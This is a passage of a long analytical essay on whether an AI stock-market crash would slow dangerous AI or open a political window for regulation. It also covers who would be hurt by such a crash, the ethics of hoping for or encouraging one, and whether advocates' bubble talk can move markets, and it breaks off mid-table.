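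Similarly, after the dot-com crash, buyers took over bankrupt companies' fiber-optic cables for a fraction of what they had cost to lay. But AI chips don't last for decades as cables do. Remmelt, who accepted Nesov's point, expected cheap computing to last for at least three years, the life of the chips. If nobody then paid to replace them, computing power would shrink.

After a crash, revenue from customers would probably still pay for a lot of computing. A commenter on *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant* estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic could each grow to about $100 billion in yearly revenue even if their models hardly improved. Using a gigawatt of data centers costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so each company could then afford about five gigawatts, for $50 billion to $75 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 was about half the estimated $100 billion,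 and the same share of it would pay for about 2.5 gigawatts. The commenter agreed that this implied a slowdown. But companies could keep running at that scale without new investors, so a crash would be unlikely to return the industry to where it was before ChatGPT.

### How much later would dangerous AI arrive?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled the link between computing power and AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially.

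In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing used for training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also takes computing. Computing therefore contributes in two ways, and after some simplifying assumptions the result is short:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing

Here *c* is a constant that can be estimated from past data. If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, which then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

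Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models, each available in several sizes. Within each family, language models trained with more computing had longer time horizons, and the relationship was roughly the one the model requires. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest language models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

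They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own plans, in which computing grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. With this planned slowdown and no crash, agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than the old trend suggests.

The formula also implies that the length of a slump matters more than its depth. At OpenAI, computing and the time horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate, so computing was also doubling about every seven months. If a crash halved the company's computing overnight but growth then resumed at the old rate, computing would recover in seven months, and every later milestone would come about seven months late. If computing instead stopped growing for three years, the delay would be close to three years, though somewhat shorter in practice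 because researchers would keep finding better algorithms with the chips they had. Under the formula, Todd's couple of years of delay would therefore require a long slump, even if the initial fall was sharp.

This argument depends on the assumption that computing limits progress more than researchers' labor does. Whitfill and colleagues warn that their model fails if AI can speed up AI research without more chips, which they call a software-only singularity. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025, now that METR thinks AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's progress. If skilled labor is the main limit on research, a company could keep using AI to do research on its existing chips through a crash.

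A crash may also change what human researchers work on. A contributor to *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, an October 2025 forum thread, suspected that nearly all the new money was going into turning language models into products, and that basic research was no easier to fund than before. Remmelt worries that after a crash, the remaining researchers would have cheap computing and no managers demanding products, and might invent something better than today's language models. He is guessing, but his worry is a reason to doubt that fewer researchers would always mean slower progress.

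### Would a delay make AI safer?

Extra time reduces the danger only if people use it to solve safety problems or agree on rules. Companies that need to save money may start by cutting their safety teams, which bring in no revenue. When Microsoft laid off 10,000 people in early 2023, it eliminated the ethics and society team in its AI division while investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. But safety teams are not secure in good times either. In 2024, in the middle of the boom, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans.

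A crash would also shrink funding for independent safety research because, as Todd pointed out, many of its donors hold AI shares. A slump that halved funding for both AI and safety could give safety researchers more time but leave fewer of them to do the work.

Investors may also return before anyone has solved the safety problems. The delay would still be worth something, since people alive today would get a few more years and governments would have more time to act. But a crash would not by itself make the eventual systems safer.

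### The argument from a political window

The political argument can also be set out in four premises:

1. A crash would leave AI companies with less money and influence to fight regulation.
2. Anger about wasted money would join the anger that many people already feel about AI's harms.
3. Lawmakers would respond by passing lasting restrictions on AI.
4. Those restrictions would make a catastrophe less likely.

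Remmelt developed the case for welcoming a crash in three posts, later collected as *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*. In the first, from October 2024, he argued that in a crash executives would be distracted and the press would turn against them, so campaigners would have a short time to win rules they couldn't get during a boom. He thought it was worth preparing for a crash even if one was unlikely.

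He compares a crash with a warning shot, an AI accident bad enough to frighten governments into acting. He writes that nobody can plan for the date of such an accident, and that AI that could cause one would already be dangerously capable. The accident might also change nothing. Scientists, for example, have continued experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though one such experiment may have caused a catastrophe. He would rather campaign while the industry is weak than wait for an accident that might kill many people.

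Knight Lee put the chance of a crash that spreads from company to company at 25%. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) agreed that Remmelt would receive $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it did not. Remmelt planned to give any winnings to an organizer who could unite communities against the weakened companies.

To win, Remmelt needed two of three things to happen: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or data center revenue below $8.5 billion in a quarter at Nvidia. He gave himself about a 25% chance, which he later cut to one in eight. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, gave him 4%. A commenter on the bet worked out that by early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both earned too much for Remmelt to win, and Abramovitch asked for his money.

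The bet did not test the kind of crash Remmelt thought most plausible, in which investors stop putting in money but most customers stay. Nvidia's shares could fall by almost half in the autumn without helping him win the bet.

### Would weaker companies lose the political fight?

Lobbying is cheap compared with building data centers. All industries together spent about $4.4 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, roughly what the five technology giants now spend on infrastructure in two days. A company in trouble can still afford lobbyists, and has more reason to hire them if it wants a rescue. Knight Lee also expected failing developers to be bought, with Microsoft perhaps acquiring OpenAI, and Remmelt agreed that this was likely. One of the richest companies in the world would then be defending OpenAI's models.

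Knight Lee doubted that a crash would cause much outrage, because only investors used to failed bets would lose money. That was more plausible in April 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. After the record share sales of 2026, ordinary savers would lose money too. Remmelt replied that many groups were already angry, including artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, families targeted by deepfakes and some Christians. He expected a crash to bring their frustrations to the surface.

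The midterm elections suggest that the anger can have political effects without a crash. Bomey reports that voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centers more than two weeks before the worst day of the sell-off. AI shares were already falling by then, but Nvidia was still reporting excellent sales. Reuters also listed fear of regulation among the reasons for November's losses, so politics may have affected share prices more than the reverse.

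### Laws that followed earlier crashes

Congress passed major laws after each of the three best-known American crashes of the past century, but most of them regulated finance.

| Crash | Main laws that followed | What they governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Securities Act and Banking Act (1933), Securities Exchange Act (1934), Public Utility Holding Company Act (1935) | Share sales, banks, stock exchanges, ownership of power companies |
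| 2000–2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Company accounts and auditors |
| 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Banks, derivatives, consumer lending |

In the 1920s, radio was one of the most exciting investments, as AI is now. Congress created a commission to license radio stations in 1927, at the height of the boom. In 1934, after the crash, it gave the job to a new agency but kept most of the old rules. The law on power companies comes closer to what advocates want, because it broke up the giant groups that had bought local utilities with borrowed money. Federal investigators had been studying those groups since 1928, so Congress had plenty of evidence when the public mood changed. But the law dealt with who owned the power companies and how they raised money, not with the dangers of electricity.

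The dot-com crash is the closest parallel to an AI crash, and it is discouraging for advocates. In May 2000, two months after the Nasdaq peaked, the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law to protect privacy online. By October 2001, as internet companies were failing, a new chairman had withdrawn the request. A change of president had a lot to do with that, but the crash clearly did not create enough pressure to save the proposal. Congress did pass a law against spam in 2003, but public anger about spam had nothing to do with investment losses.

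Congress instead passed Sarbanes-Oxley, which dealt with fraudulent accounts. President Bush signed it more than two years after the Nasdaq's peak, but only five weeks after the telephone company WorldCom admitted to hiding billions of dollars in costs. The scandal gave the bill its final push, and lawmakers tried to fix what had cost people their money. After the 2008 crash, they regulated mortgages and derivatives because those had caused the losses.

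If AI shares crashed because companies had borrowed too much and invested in their own customers, the natural response would be rules on borrowing and accounting. An early sign of this came on the day Nvidia's shares fell 14%, when Reuters reported that the market regulator was examining the company's accounting, according to Bomey. Such an investigation could uncover fraud, but it would not show whether the next model can help make a biological weapon.

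### Rescue instead of restriction

During a slump, a government may also protect the industry that advocates want it to restrain. In 1933, the National Industrial Recovery Act let companies in the same industry agree on prices and output, which antitrust law normally forbids. In October 2008, Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system, almost two years before it tightened financial regulation with the Dodd-Frank Act. Karthik Tadepalli, replying to Remmelt, expected the US government to prop up AI companies too, because of competition with China. Remmelt disagreed, but said he might change his mind if he saw support on the scale of the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion package for chipmaking and science.

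A rescue can come with conditions, however, and the car industry's rescue is advocates' best precedent. In May 2009, while General Motors and Chrysler depended on public money, ten carmakers accepted a plan for much stricter fuel economy. The plan regulated the technology itself, and the companies were in a weak position to fight it. But a 2007 law had already required the government to tighten the standards, and a Supreme Court ruling that year had opened the way to regulating greenhouse gases from cars. A broader climate bill, which lacked this groundwork, failed in the Senate in 2010.

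Any restrictions would also have to cover the most dangerous systems. Remmelt himself expects human-level AI to become harder to regulate after a crash, because the public will doubt that anyone can build it. He hopes to avoid this problem with rules that other groups want for their own reasons, such as limits on data scraping, protections for workers, product liability and limits on computing power. Limits on computing power would slow the largest training runs directly, but protections for workers might not slow them at all. A reader called huw, replying to Remmelt's earlier question in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, suggested using the lull in lobbying to pass controls on large models and negotiate treaties. Those measures would address the danger more directly, but they also depend most on people believing the danger is real.

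### When a crash would be good news

The argument for welcoming a crash because it would slow AI depends on the slump lasting for years, reaching the leading developers, and coming at the right time. If dangerous systems are a year away, companies can build them with the cash and data centers they already have. If they are 30 years away, investors will probably have returned long before then. A delay is worth most to someone who expects the danger in perhaps three to ten years and thinks safety researchers or regulators could use the extra time well.

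For a crash to lead to new AI laws, it must come with a reason to regulate AI itself, such as a scandal about a dangerous product, and lawmakers must have a bill they can pass quickly. The government must also fear AI more than it fears losing the industry.

It would be hard to get both benefits from one crash. A mild crash might bankrupt some neoclouds while Google kept building. A crash deep enough to stop Google would probably come with a general recession, which is when governments are most tempted to rescue their industries.

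Even a small benefit could matter greatly because advocates believe the stakes are so high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and thinks a crash would lower it to 9.9%. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average, enough to weigh against the harm of a severe recession. But if the crash raised the chance to 10.1%, perhaps because a government took over a bankrupt developer and sped up its work, the expected loss would be just as large. So an advocate who welcomes a crash has to be fairly confident that it would reduce the danger. A crash would probably delay AI, which gives some support for that confidence, but the laws that followed past crashes give very little.

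## Who would be hurt by a crash

A crash in AI shares would hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI. Savers own shares in AI companies through index funds and pensions. When their savings shrink, they spend less, and other people lose work. AI companies have also borrowed heavily, so their lenders would lose money too, as would the savers whose money they lend.

### Savings and pensions

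An index fund holds the companies in an index in proportion to their market value, so a saver's stake in AI grows automatically as AI shares rise. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. A global fund usually has less in AI.

Suppose a saver has $200,000 in a fund with 40% in AI-exposed firms. In a crash, shares in those firms fall 50% and all others fall 10%. The saver loses $40,000 of the $80,000 in AI-exposed firms and $12,000 of the other $120,000, for a total of $52,000, or 26%. If the fund had half its money in AI-exposed firms, as the S&P 500 does, the loss would be $60,000.

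A saver aged 30 has time to recover. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, the remaining $148,000 will grow back to $200,000 in about six years. This saver also has yet to buy most of the shares they will buy in their lifetime, and can now buy them at lower prices. If they keep a steady job through the crash, they could even end up richer because of it.

A saver aged 64 who plans to retire next year would be hurt more. If they draw 4% of their savings in the first year of retirement, they would get $5,920 instead of $8,000, and waiting for prices to recover could mean working until 70. Many retirement plans move older savers into bonds for this reason. If half the money were in bonds that kept their value, the loss would be $26,000.

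All this applies to pensions whose value depends on the market, such as the American 401(k). A traditional pension instead promises a fixed income, and the employer has to make up any shortfall. A retired teacher with such a pension would receive the same check after a crash as before, but the state might have to raise taxes or cut services to pay for it. If a private employer goes bankrupt, a federal insurer takes over the pension and pays it up to a legal limit.

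Share ownership is widespread but very unequal. *Has Broader Stock Market Participation Changed How Interest Rates Affect the Economy?* (Morelli, 2026) describes how share ownership has spread over the past four decades. By 2022, 58% of American families owned shares, counting retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. But the richest tenth of households own nearly 90% of the total value, so they would bear most of the direct losses.

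### From savings to spending

People who feel poorer spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. The economist Menzie Chinn's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Econbrowser, 2026) cites estimates that for each dollar of wealth gained or lost, Americans changed their spending by about 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. The effect per dollar has weakened because rich people, who own more of the wealth than they used to, adjust their spending less. But a crash would now affect a larger part of households' wealth, since shares make up 31% of their net worth, up from 26% in 2000.

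Chinn applied the newer estimate to the roughly $3 trillion that households lost in the first week of November. It implies that they would cut spending by about $80 billion, which is small compared with the $22.5 trillion that American consumers spend in a year.

A repeat of the dot-com crash would be much worse. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in an essay for *The Economist* (republished by Ara, 2025) that it would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She thought it could cut growth in American consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by two points, not counting the effect of cuts in business investment. By her numbers, households would spend 3 to 4 cents less for each dollar lost, which is closer to the estimate for 2000 than to the one for 2019.

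Other economists expect smaller losses. Econbrowser's *What If?* assumes a 26% fall in the $51 trillion that households held in shares and funds in mid-2025, or about $13 trillion. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, imagines share prices falling from 40 times company earnings to 30, which is slightly above their historical average. That would cost households about $10 trillion. Relative to the size of the economy, this is half what they lost in 2006–2009. He thinks they would cut spending by only about 2 cents for each dollar lost.

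| Scenario | Loss to US households | Effect on US consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in the first week of November 2026 | $3 trillion | −0.4% |
| Share prices fall to 30 times earnings | $10 trillion | −0.9% |
| Shares fall 26% | $13 trillion | −1.5% |
| Gopinath's repeat of the dot-com crash | over $20 trillion | −3.5 points of growth |

The effects of the $10 trillion and $13 trillion losses are rough calculations that use 2 cents and 2.6 cents per dollar.

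In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used a model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting to estimate how much of today's economy depends on the boom. According to the model, building data centers has raised American output by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports such as chips. Including the stock market boom raises the figure to 0.6%. If both the building and the stock market boom went into reverse, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which Furman describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

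Furman's estimate is much milder than Gopinath's, probably because he removes only the gains in AI shares, while she imagines a deep fall across the whole market. He also assumes the Federal Reserve would respond by lowering interest rates, as it usually does. His simulation includes no bankrupt lenders or panic, and he calls it "just one model, not the definitive truth".

Chinn also thinks a crash need not cause a recession. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), he cites an estimate that rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025. Spending has since been growing at 2.5% a year, so losing that support would slow its growth but not make it shrink. He makes an exception for a disorderly crash, which would frighten households and firms into holding on to their money.

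Mitra and Rapach (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, are more worried. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, they studied what would happen to spending if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%, and concluded that the cuts would be large by historical standards. They also find that spending has become more sensitive to the stock market over time. This is compatible with each dollar of lost wealth having a weaker effect, because a 25% fall now wipes out many more dollars.

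### From spending to jobs

The richest tenth of American earners accounted for half of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to Moody's research reported by Fortune (2025). When they cut back, the people who cook their meals and renovate their kitchens lose income, even if those workers own no shares.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, found evidence of this by comparing jobs and pay across American counties. Some counties hold much more stock market wealth than others, so they gain more when national share prices rise. Where wealth rose more, employment grew in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in those that sell to the whole country, as one would expect if local shareholders were spending their gains. The researchers calculate that a 20% rise in share prices would increase the country's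 total wage bill by at least 1.7% if the central bank did nothing to offset it. If the effect is equally strong in reverse, a 20% fall would cut the wage bill by a similar amount.

Workers in the AI industry and in construction would also lose their jobs in a crash. Most of the chips in an American data center come from abroad, but about 90% of the construction spending stays in the country, so electricians and builders would lose work when companies canceled projects. Chip factories in East Asia would lose orders. *What Happened to Workers Who Joined the Last Tech Boom?* (Matray, 2026) reports that outcomes for software workers in that boom varied widely.

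Losing a job in a recession can reduce a person's earnings for decades. The standard study, *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) by the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. It compared them with similar men who kept their jobs and added up the difference in earnings over 20 years, giving less weight to later losses. The laid-off men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

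For a man earning $60,000, that comes to $84,000 in good times and $168,000 in bad times. Even the smaller loss is more than the $52,000 that the saver with the index fund lost. The study covers only men with steady jobs at larger firms, and people who change jobs often may lose less. But it suggests that layoffs could do more harm than shrinking pensions, at least to the people laid off. In an earlier study of men in Pennsylvania, Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving workers rose by 50% to 100% in the year after a mass layoff.

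A deeper recession after a crash would cause more layoffs and do more harm to each worker laid off. In Furman's model, the boom has lowered unemployment by only about 0.3 percentage points. Reversing that would eliminate several hundred thousand jobs, but would not by itself push unemployment near 8%.

### From bonds and private credit to lenders

Shareholders lose money before lenders do, so the damage spreads further when companies have borrowed more. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought that an AI bust would hurt shareholders but was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because companies were funding little of the boom with debt. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) took a similar view that month. It noted that the dot-com crash had led to only a mild recession in the United States, but warned that the danger would grow if companies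 borrowed to build data centers.

Companies have since done so, issuing about $450 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by early September 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the September record of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports the figure alongside an interview in which the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said asset prices could see "some correction". In November, the Bank estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion, as Dow Jones reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some of those commitments are leases and guarantees for data centers that other companies own, so they do not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts.

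Much of the lending comes from pension funds, insurers and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to an OECD estimate cited by the Bank of England. A life insurer might, for example, make a 15-year loan to a data center whose only tenant is a neocloud. If the neocloud went bankrupt in the fourth year, the insurer could seize the building, but it might not support the newest chips, and few other tenants would want it in a crash.

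The insurer's shareholders would take the first loss. Its customers would normally still get their money, and if the insurer failed, American state guarantee schemes would cover most annuities up to about $250,000. Savers who put money directly into private credit funds have less protection. Several such funds received many withdrawal requests in the first half of 2026, and some limited how much investors could take out.

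A crash would also make borrowing harder for companies that have nothing to do with AI. For its July report, the Bank modeled a crash in which American shares fell by 45% over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rose by 3.5 percentage points. In that scenario, Britain's output fell by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit caused about half of that fall, and lower share prices caused about 36%. A British bakery chain renewing a £10 million loan on those terms would pay £350,000 more in interest each year.

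Banks look fairly safe. The Bank of England had already tested British banks against worse recessions and found that they had enough capital to survive. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) finds that euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI but could lose money through their links with investment funds and other lenders.

Central bankers worry most about several things going wrong at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 describes the financing of AI as "complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Investors who lose money on AI shares may have to sell government bonds to repay their own loans, which would raise borrowing costs just as governments needed money to support the unemployed. This did not happen in the autumn sell-off, and the Bank found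 that little of the trouble had spread to other markets. But the reason Gourinchas gave for staying calm in 2025 is much weaker now.

### Who would lose least

People with secure jobs and no shares would lose least. A retired civil servant with a fixed pension and some money in an insured bank account might hardly notice a crash. Some people would gain. In Furman's model, the AI boom has pushed up interest rates and held back housing, so a crash could make mortgages cheaper for people who still had a job.

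Rich investors would lose the most money, but they could best afford it. Someone with $10 million who loses 26% of it still has $7.4 million. A waiter who owns no shares but loses his job because rich people are eating out less may miss his rent.

Investors who sell before a crash would keep their gains. Before Anthropic's share sale, Scherer (2026) argued in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* that a successful sale would move risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people. The sale succeeded, and more of any future loss will now fall on savers who own the stock through their funds.

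### Foreseeing a harm, hoping for it and aiming at it

An advocate can foresee these harms without wanting them. A group might campaign for a legal limit on the largest training runs and expect AI shares to fall if the law passes. If the law passed and the shares rose, the group would still have got what it wanted. Another group might spread alarm about AI shares so that investors flee and companies run out of money, a plan that depends on the shares falling.

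Many philosophers think the difference matters. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The group that spreads alarm can hardly claim that it aims only at AI companies' budgets and that savers' losses are a side effect, because the fall in the share price is the savers' loss. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would reject the doctrine and ask only how much harm each campaign does and how much it prevents.

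Hoping is harder to judge. A patient who needs a heart transplant hopes for a donor heart, knowing that somebody has to die first. Most people wouldn't blame the patient, but they would be appalled if the patient cheered at news of a car accident. An advocate who hopes that AI companies will run short of money, but would much prefer that no savers were hurt, has done nothing worse than the patient who hopes for a heart, while one who likes the thought of AI investors losing their savings is hoping for the harm itself.

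People can therefore welcome a crash without ill will, but anyone who encourages talk of a bubble in order to cause a crash is trying to cause harm, even if they have a good reason.

### Does extinction risk outweigh a recession?

One argument is that the risk of extinction outweighs the harm of a crash, because people recover from recessions but not from extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing. On this view, someone who refuses to hope for a crash because it would hurt pensions is like a mayor who refuses to evacuate a city because the shops would lose business.

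Suppose a severe global recession would cause 500,000 early deaths (an invented number). With about 8 billion people alive, a crash that set off such a recession would save as many lives on average as it took if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 16,000. That is a very small reduction, and anyone who takes the danger seriously might expect a crash to achieve it.

But a crash could also increase the danger. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 55% chance that a crash would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a 45% chance that it would raise the risk by the same amount. On average the crash would save 800,000 lives, which is more than would be lost in the recession. If the chances are 53% and 47%, it would save only 480,000, which is fewer. Nobody can estimate such chances to within two percentage points. Counting future generations would make the recession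 almost irrelevant, but the answer would then depend on whether a crash is more likely to lower the risk or raise it.

The people a crash would hurt have also not agreed to it. Investors accept that prices may fall, but not that somebody may cause a panic on purpose, and the waiter never accepted any market risk. Advocates can answer that AI companies are risking everybody's lives, including the savers' and the waiter's, without asking. That is a good reason to restrain the companies, but it is less clear that it justifies harming people who are not endangering anyone.

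Governments sometimes harm people without their consent for the general good. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to stop inflation, knowing that many people would lose their jobs, and unemployment reached 10.8%. But Congress had given the Federal Reserve responsibility for prices and could have taken it away. Nobody has elected an AI safety group or given it a similar job, and voters can't remove it if it judges wrongly.

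Many people also object to hoping for other people's losses, even if the hope has no effect. A private hope may hurt nobody, as a utilitarian would say, but an advocate who wants a crash is more likely to believe weak evidence that one is coming, and then to repeat it to people who could lose their savings.

### The case for early warnings

The best argument for speaking up about a bubble is that staying silent also hurts people. If there is a bubble, it will end whether or not anyone mentions it. Until then, more people will buy at inflated prices, companies will borrow more, and workers will plan their careers around jobs that won't last. An early warning could persuade some savers to buy less and some lenders to refuse loans. The bubble would then stop growing sooner and do less damage when it ended.

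Suppose a share is really worth $100, sells for $130 today and would reach $200 in two years if nobody objected. The price falls by 23% if the bubble ends now and by half if it ends in two years, when somebody who bought at the top loses $100 a share. Part of that loss is another person's gain, because whoever sold at $200 keeps the money. But nobody gets back the labor and materials that went into unnecessary data centers, and nobody else gains what laid-off workers lose.

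A warning could still prevent a lot of waste. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Most of that money is still unspent. An advocate who believes there is a bubble but keeps quiet to avoid upsetting savers may leave them with a bigger loss later.

The argument works only if there is a bubble. Furman told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that he had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year but was worth more than Ford or General Motors. The shares have since risen by about 2,000%. Anyone who sold $10,000 of them on his advice missed out on roughly $200,000. He says no future collapse could prove him right about 2017, and he now keeps his savings in a fund that owns companies all over the world.

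Even a correct warning can come too early to help. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked publicly whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The S&P 500 then doubled by March 2000. At its low in October 2002, it was still slightly higher than on the day of his speech. Investors who sold immediately gained nothing, and even a warning from the Fed chairman did not stop the bubble from growing.

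A warning can also come too late. Once investors have borrowed heavily to buy shares, a fall in prices forces them to sell, which pushes prices down further. A warning at that stage may set off the full crash instead of making it smaller. The Bank of England reported in July that hedge funds had greatly increased their borrowing to invest in shares, so a sudden panic would be more dangerous now than two years ago.

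The wording of a warning also matters. Advising people not to keep more in AI shares than they can afford to lose protects those who follow the advice, and does little harm if there is no bubble. Urging them to sell before everyone else does encourages a rush to sell in which the slowest lose most. Calls for AI companies to disclose their hidden commitments could also reduce the damage without telling anybody to sell. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank already give careful warnings, so an AI safety group would help mainly by reaching people who don't read central banks' reports.

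An advocate who uses the early-warning argument has to want the crash to be small. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that a crash will slow AI for years, which requires a deep and lasting slump. The two aims overlap in one case, where warnings end a bubble early, because savers would lose less and companies would build fewer data centers. But if investors came back a few months later, AI development would have lost very little time, even though savers had escaped the worst losses.

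## Whether advocates' words can move markets

Talk of an AI bubble can protect savers or deprive AI companies of money only if investors act on it. An advocate who encourages such talk to slow AI is relying on people to repeat it until many investors hear it and sell. The selling must then make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money, so that they cancel projects that are no longer profitable.

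Investors may sell in response to talk of a bubble even if they don't believe it. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. An investor who thinks Nvidia's price is fair may still sell today if she expects other investors to panic tomorrow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can borrow $10 billion at 7% to build a data center that would earn $900 million a year. It pays $700 million in interest and keeps $200 million. If lenders grow nervous and ask for 9.5%, the interest rises to $950 million, and the company drops the project.

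Some investors will never trade in response to a story. Index funds could buy as much as 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and their managers can't sell those shares just because they have read something alarming about the company.

### Stories that spread like diseases

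The Yale economist Robert Shiller, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on asset prices, has done the most to get economists to take popular stories seriously. In *Narrative Economics*, Shiller (2017) argues that people use stories to justify decisions about spending and investing, whether or not the stories are true. He thinks stories can sometimes be the main reason a recession is severe.

Shiller borrows a model of epidemics from 1927, as the Cato Institute's *Narrative Economics*, a review of his later book, explains. In its simplest form, the model divides the population into the share *S* who have not heard the story, the share *I* who are spreading it, and the rest, who have lost interest. With *c* for how easily the story catches on and *r* for how fast people tire of it:

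change in *I* = *c* × *S* × *I* − *r* × *I*

The story spreads as long as *c* × *S* is greater than *r*. If *c* is twice *r*, it spreads until half the population has heard it and then dies down, because the people still talking about it mostly meet others who already know. Social media have made many stories more contagious, as Shiller says in Conversable Economist's *Robert Shiller on Narrative Economics* (2021), but they have not changed this basic pattern.

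If the model is roughly right, an extra voice matters most when a story is new. Central banks, a former head of the market regulator and *Foreign Affairs* have already told the AI bubble story, so an advocate who repeats it in December 2026 will reach few undecided professional investors. A new fact could start the story spreading again, but nobody knows how to make a story go viral on purpose.

The evidence that stories cause booms and slumps is also limited. Shiller wrote that he knew of no controlled experiment that proved it. The economists Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry have since tried to measure the effect, using software to detect the stories that companies tell about themselves. Companies that adopted optimistic stories later expanded, even though the stories did not predict better results. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of narratives* (2024),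 such stories account for 32% of the fall in output in the early-2000s recession, which followed the dot-com crash, and 18% in the recession after the 2008 crisis.

Those are large effects, though the estimates depend on Flynn and Sastry's model of the economy. They also concern what managers believe about their own businesses, and the managers of AI companies are probably among the people least likely to adopt an AI safety group's opinion of their share price.

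### Pessimism in a newspaper column

The best-known study of how talk affects share prices is Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007), which examined "Abreast of the Market", a daily column in the *Wall Street Journal*, from 1984 to 1999. Tetlock used a computer program to sort the column's words into categories from a psychological dictionary, then combined the counts into one measure of pessimism, which depended mainly on words of weakness and negativity. He tested whether a pessimistic column predicted the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, after accounting for earlier price movements.

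A typical increase in the columns' pessimism was followed by a fall of only 0.081% in the Dow the next trading day, Investment Executive reported, or about $8 on a $10,000 investment. Prices regained almost all of this within a week. They should have stayed down if the columns had contained real news about companies' profits, so Tetlock concluded that the columns affected investors' mood but contained no new information about what shares were worth.

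The *Journal*'s columnists took turns, and the day's news did not decide whose turn it was. The market rose by a few hundredths of a percent when a habitual optimist was writing and fell by about as much when a pessimist was. This pattern is hard to explain by something else making both the columnist and the investors gloomy, so the writing itself probably had some effect.

The effect is larger during recessions. In *New York Times* columns from 1905 to 2005, a similar change in tone moved the Dow by 0.12% a day during recessions and by 0.035% the rest of the time. Bubble talk would therefore have the most influence when prices are already falling, which is also when a panic would hurt savers most.

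Even the larger figure would make little difference to how much AI companies raise. If a gloomy column had lowered the price of Anthropic's record share sale by 0.081%, the company would have received $76 million less out of $93.5 billion. That would pay for less than ten hours of the computing it has committed to buy over the next year. A single company's shares swing more than an index does, so the true effect might be several times larger, but even that would pay for only a few days of computing. Few advocates can also expect to reach as many readers as the *Wall Street Journal* does.

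### Opinions and facts in three sell-offs

Commentators have blamed much larger falls on a speech, a new AI model and a report.

| Event | What investors learned | First-day fall | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
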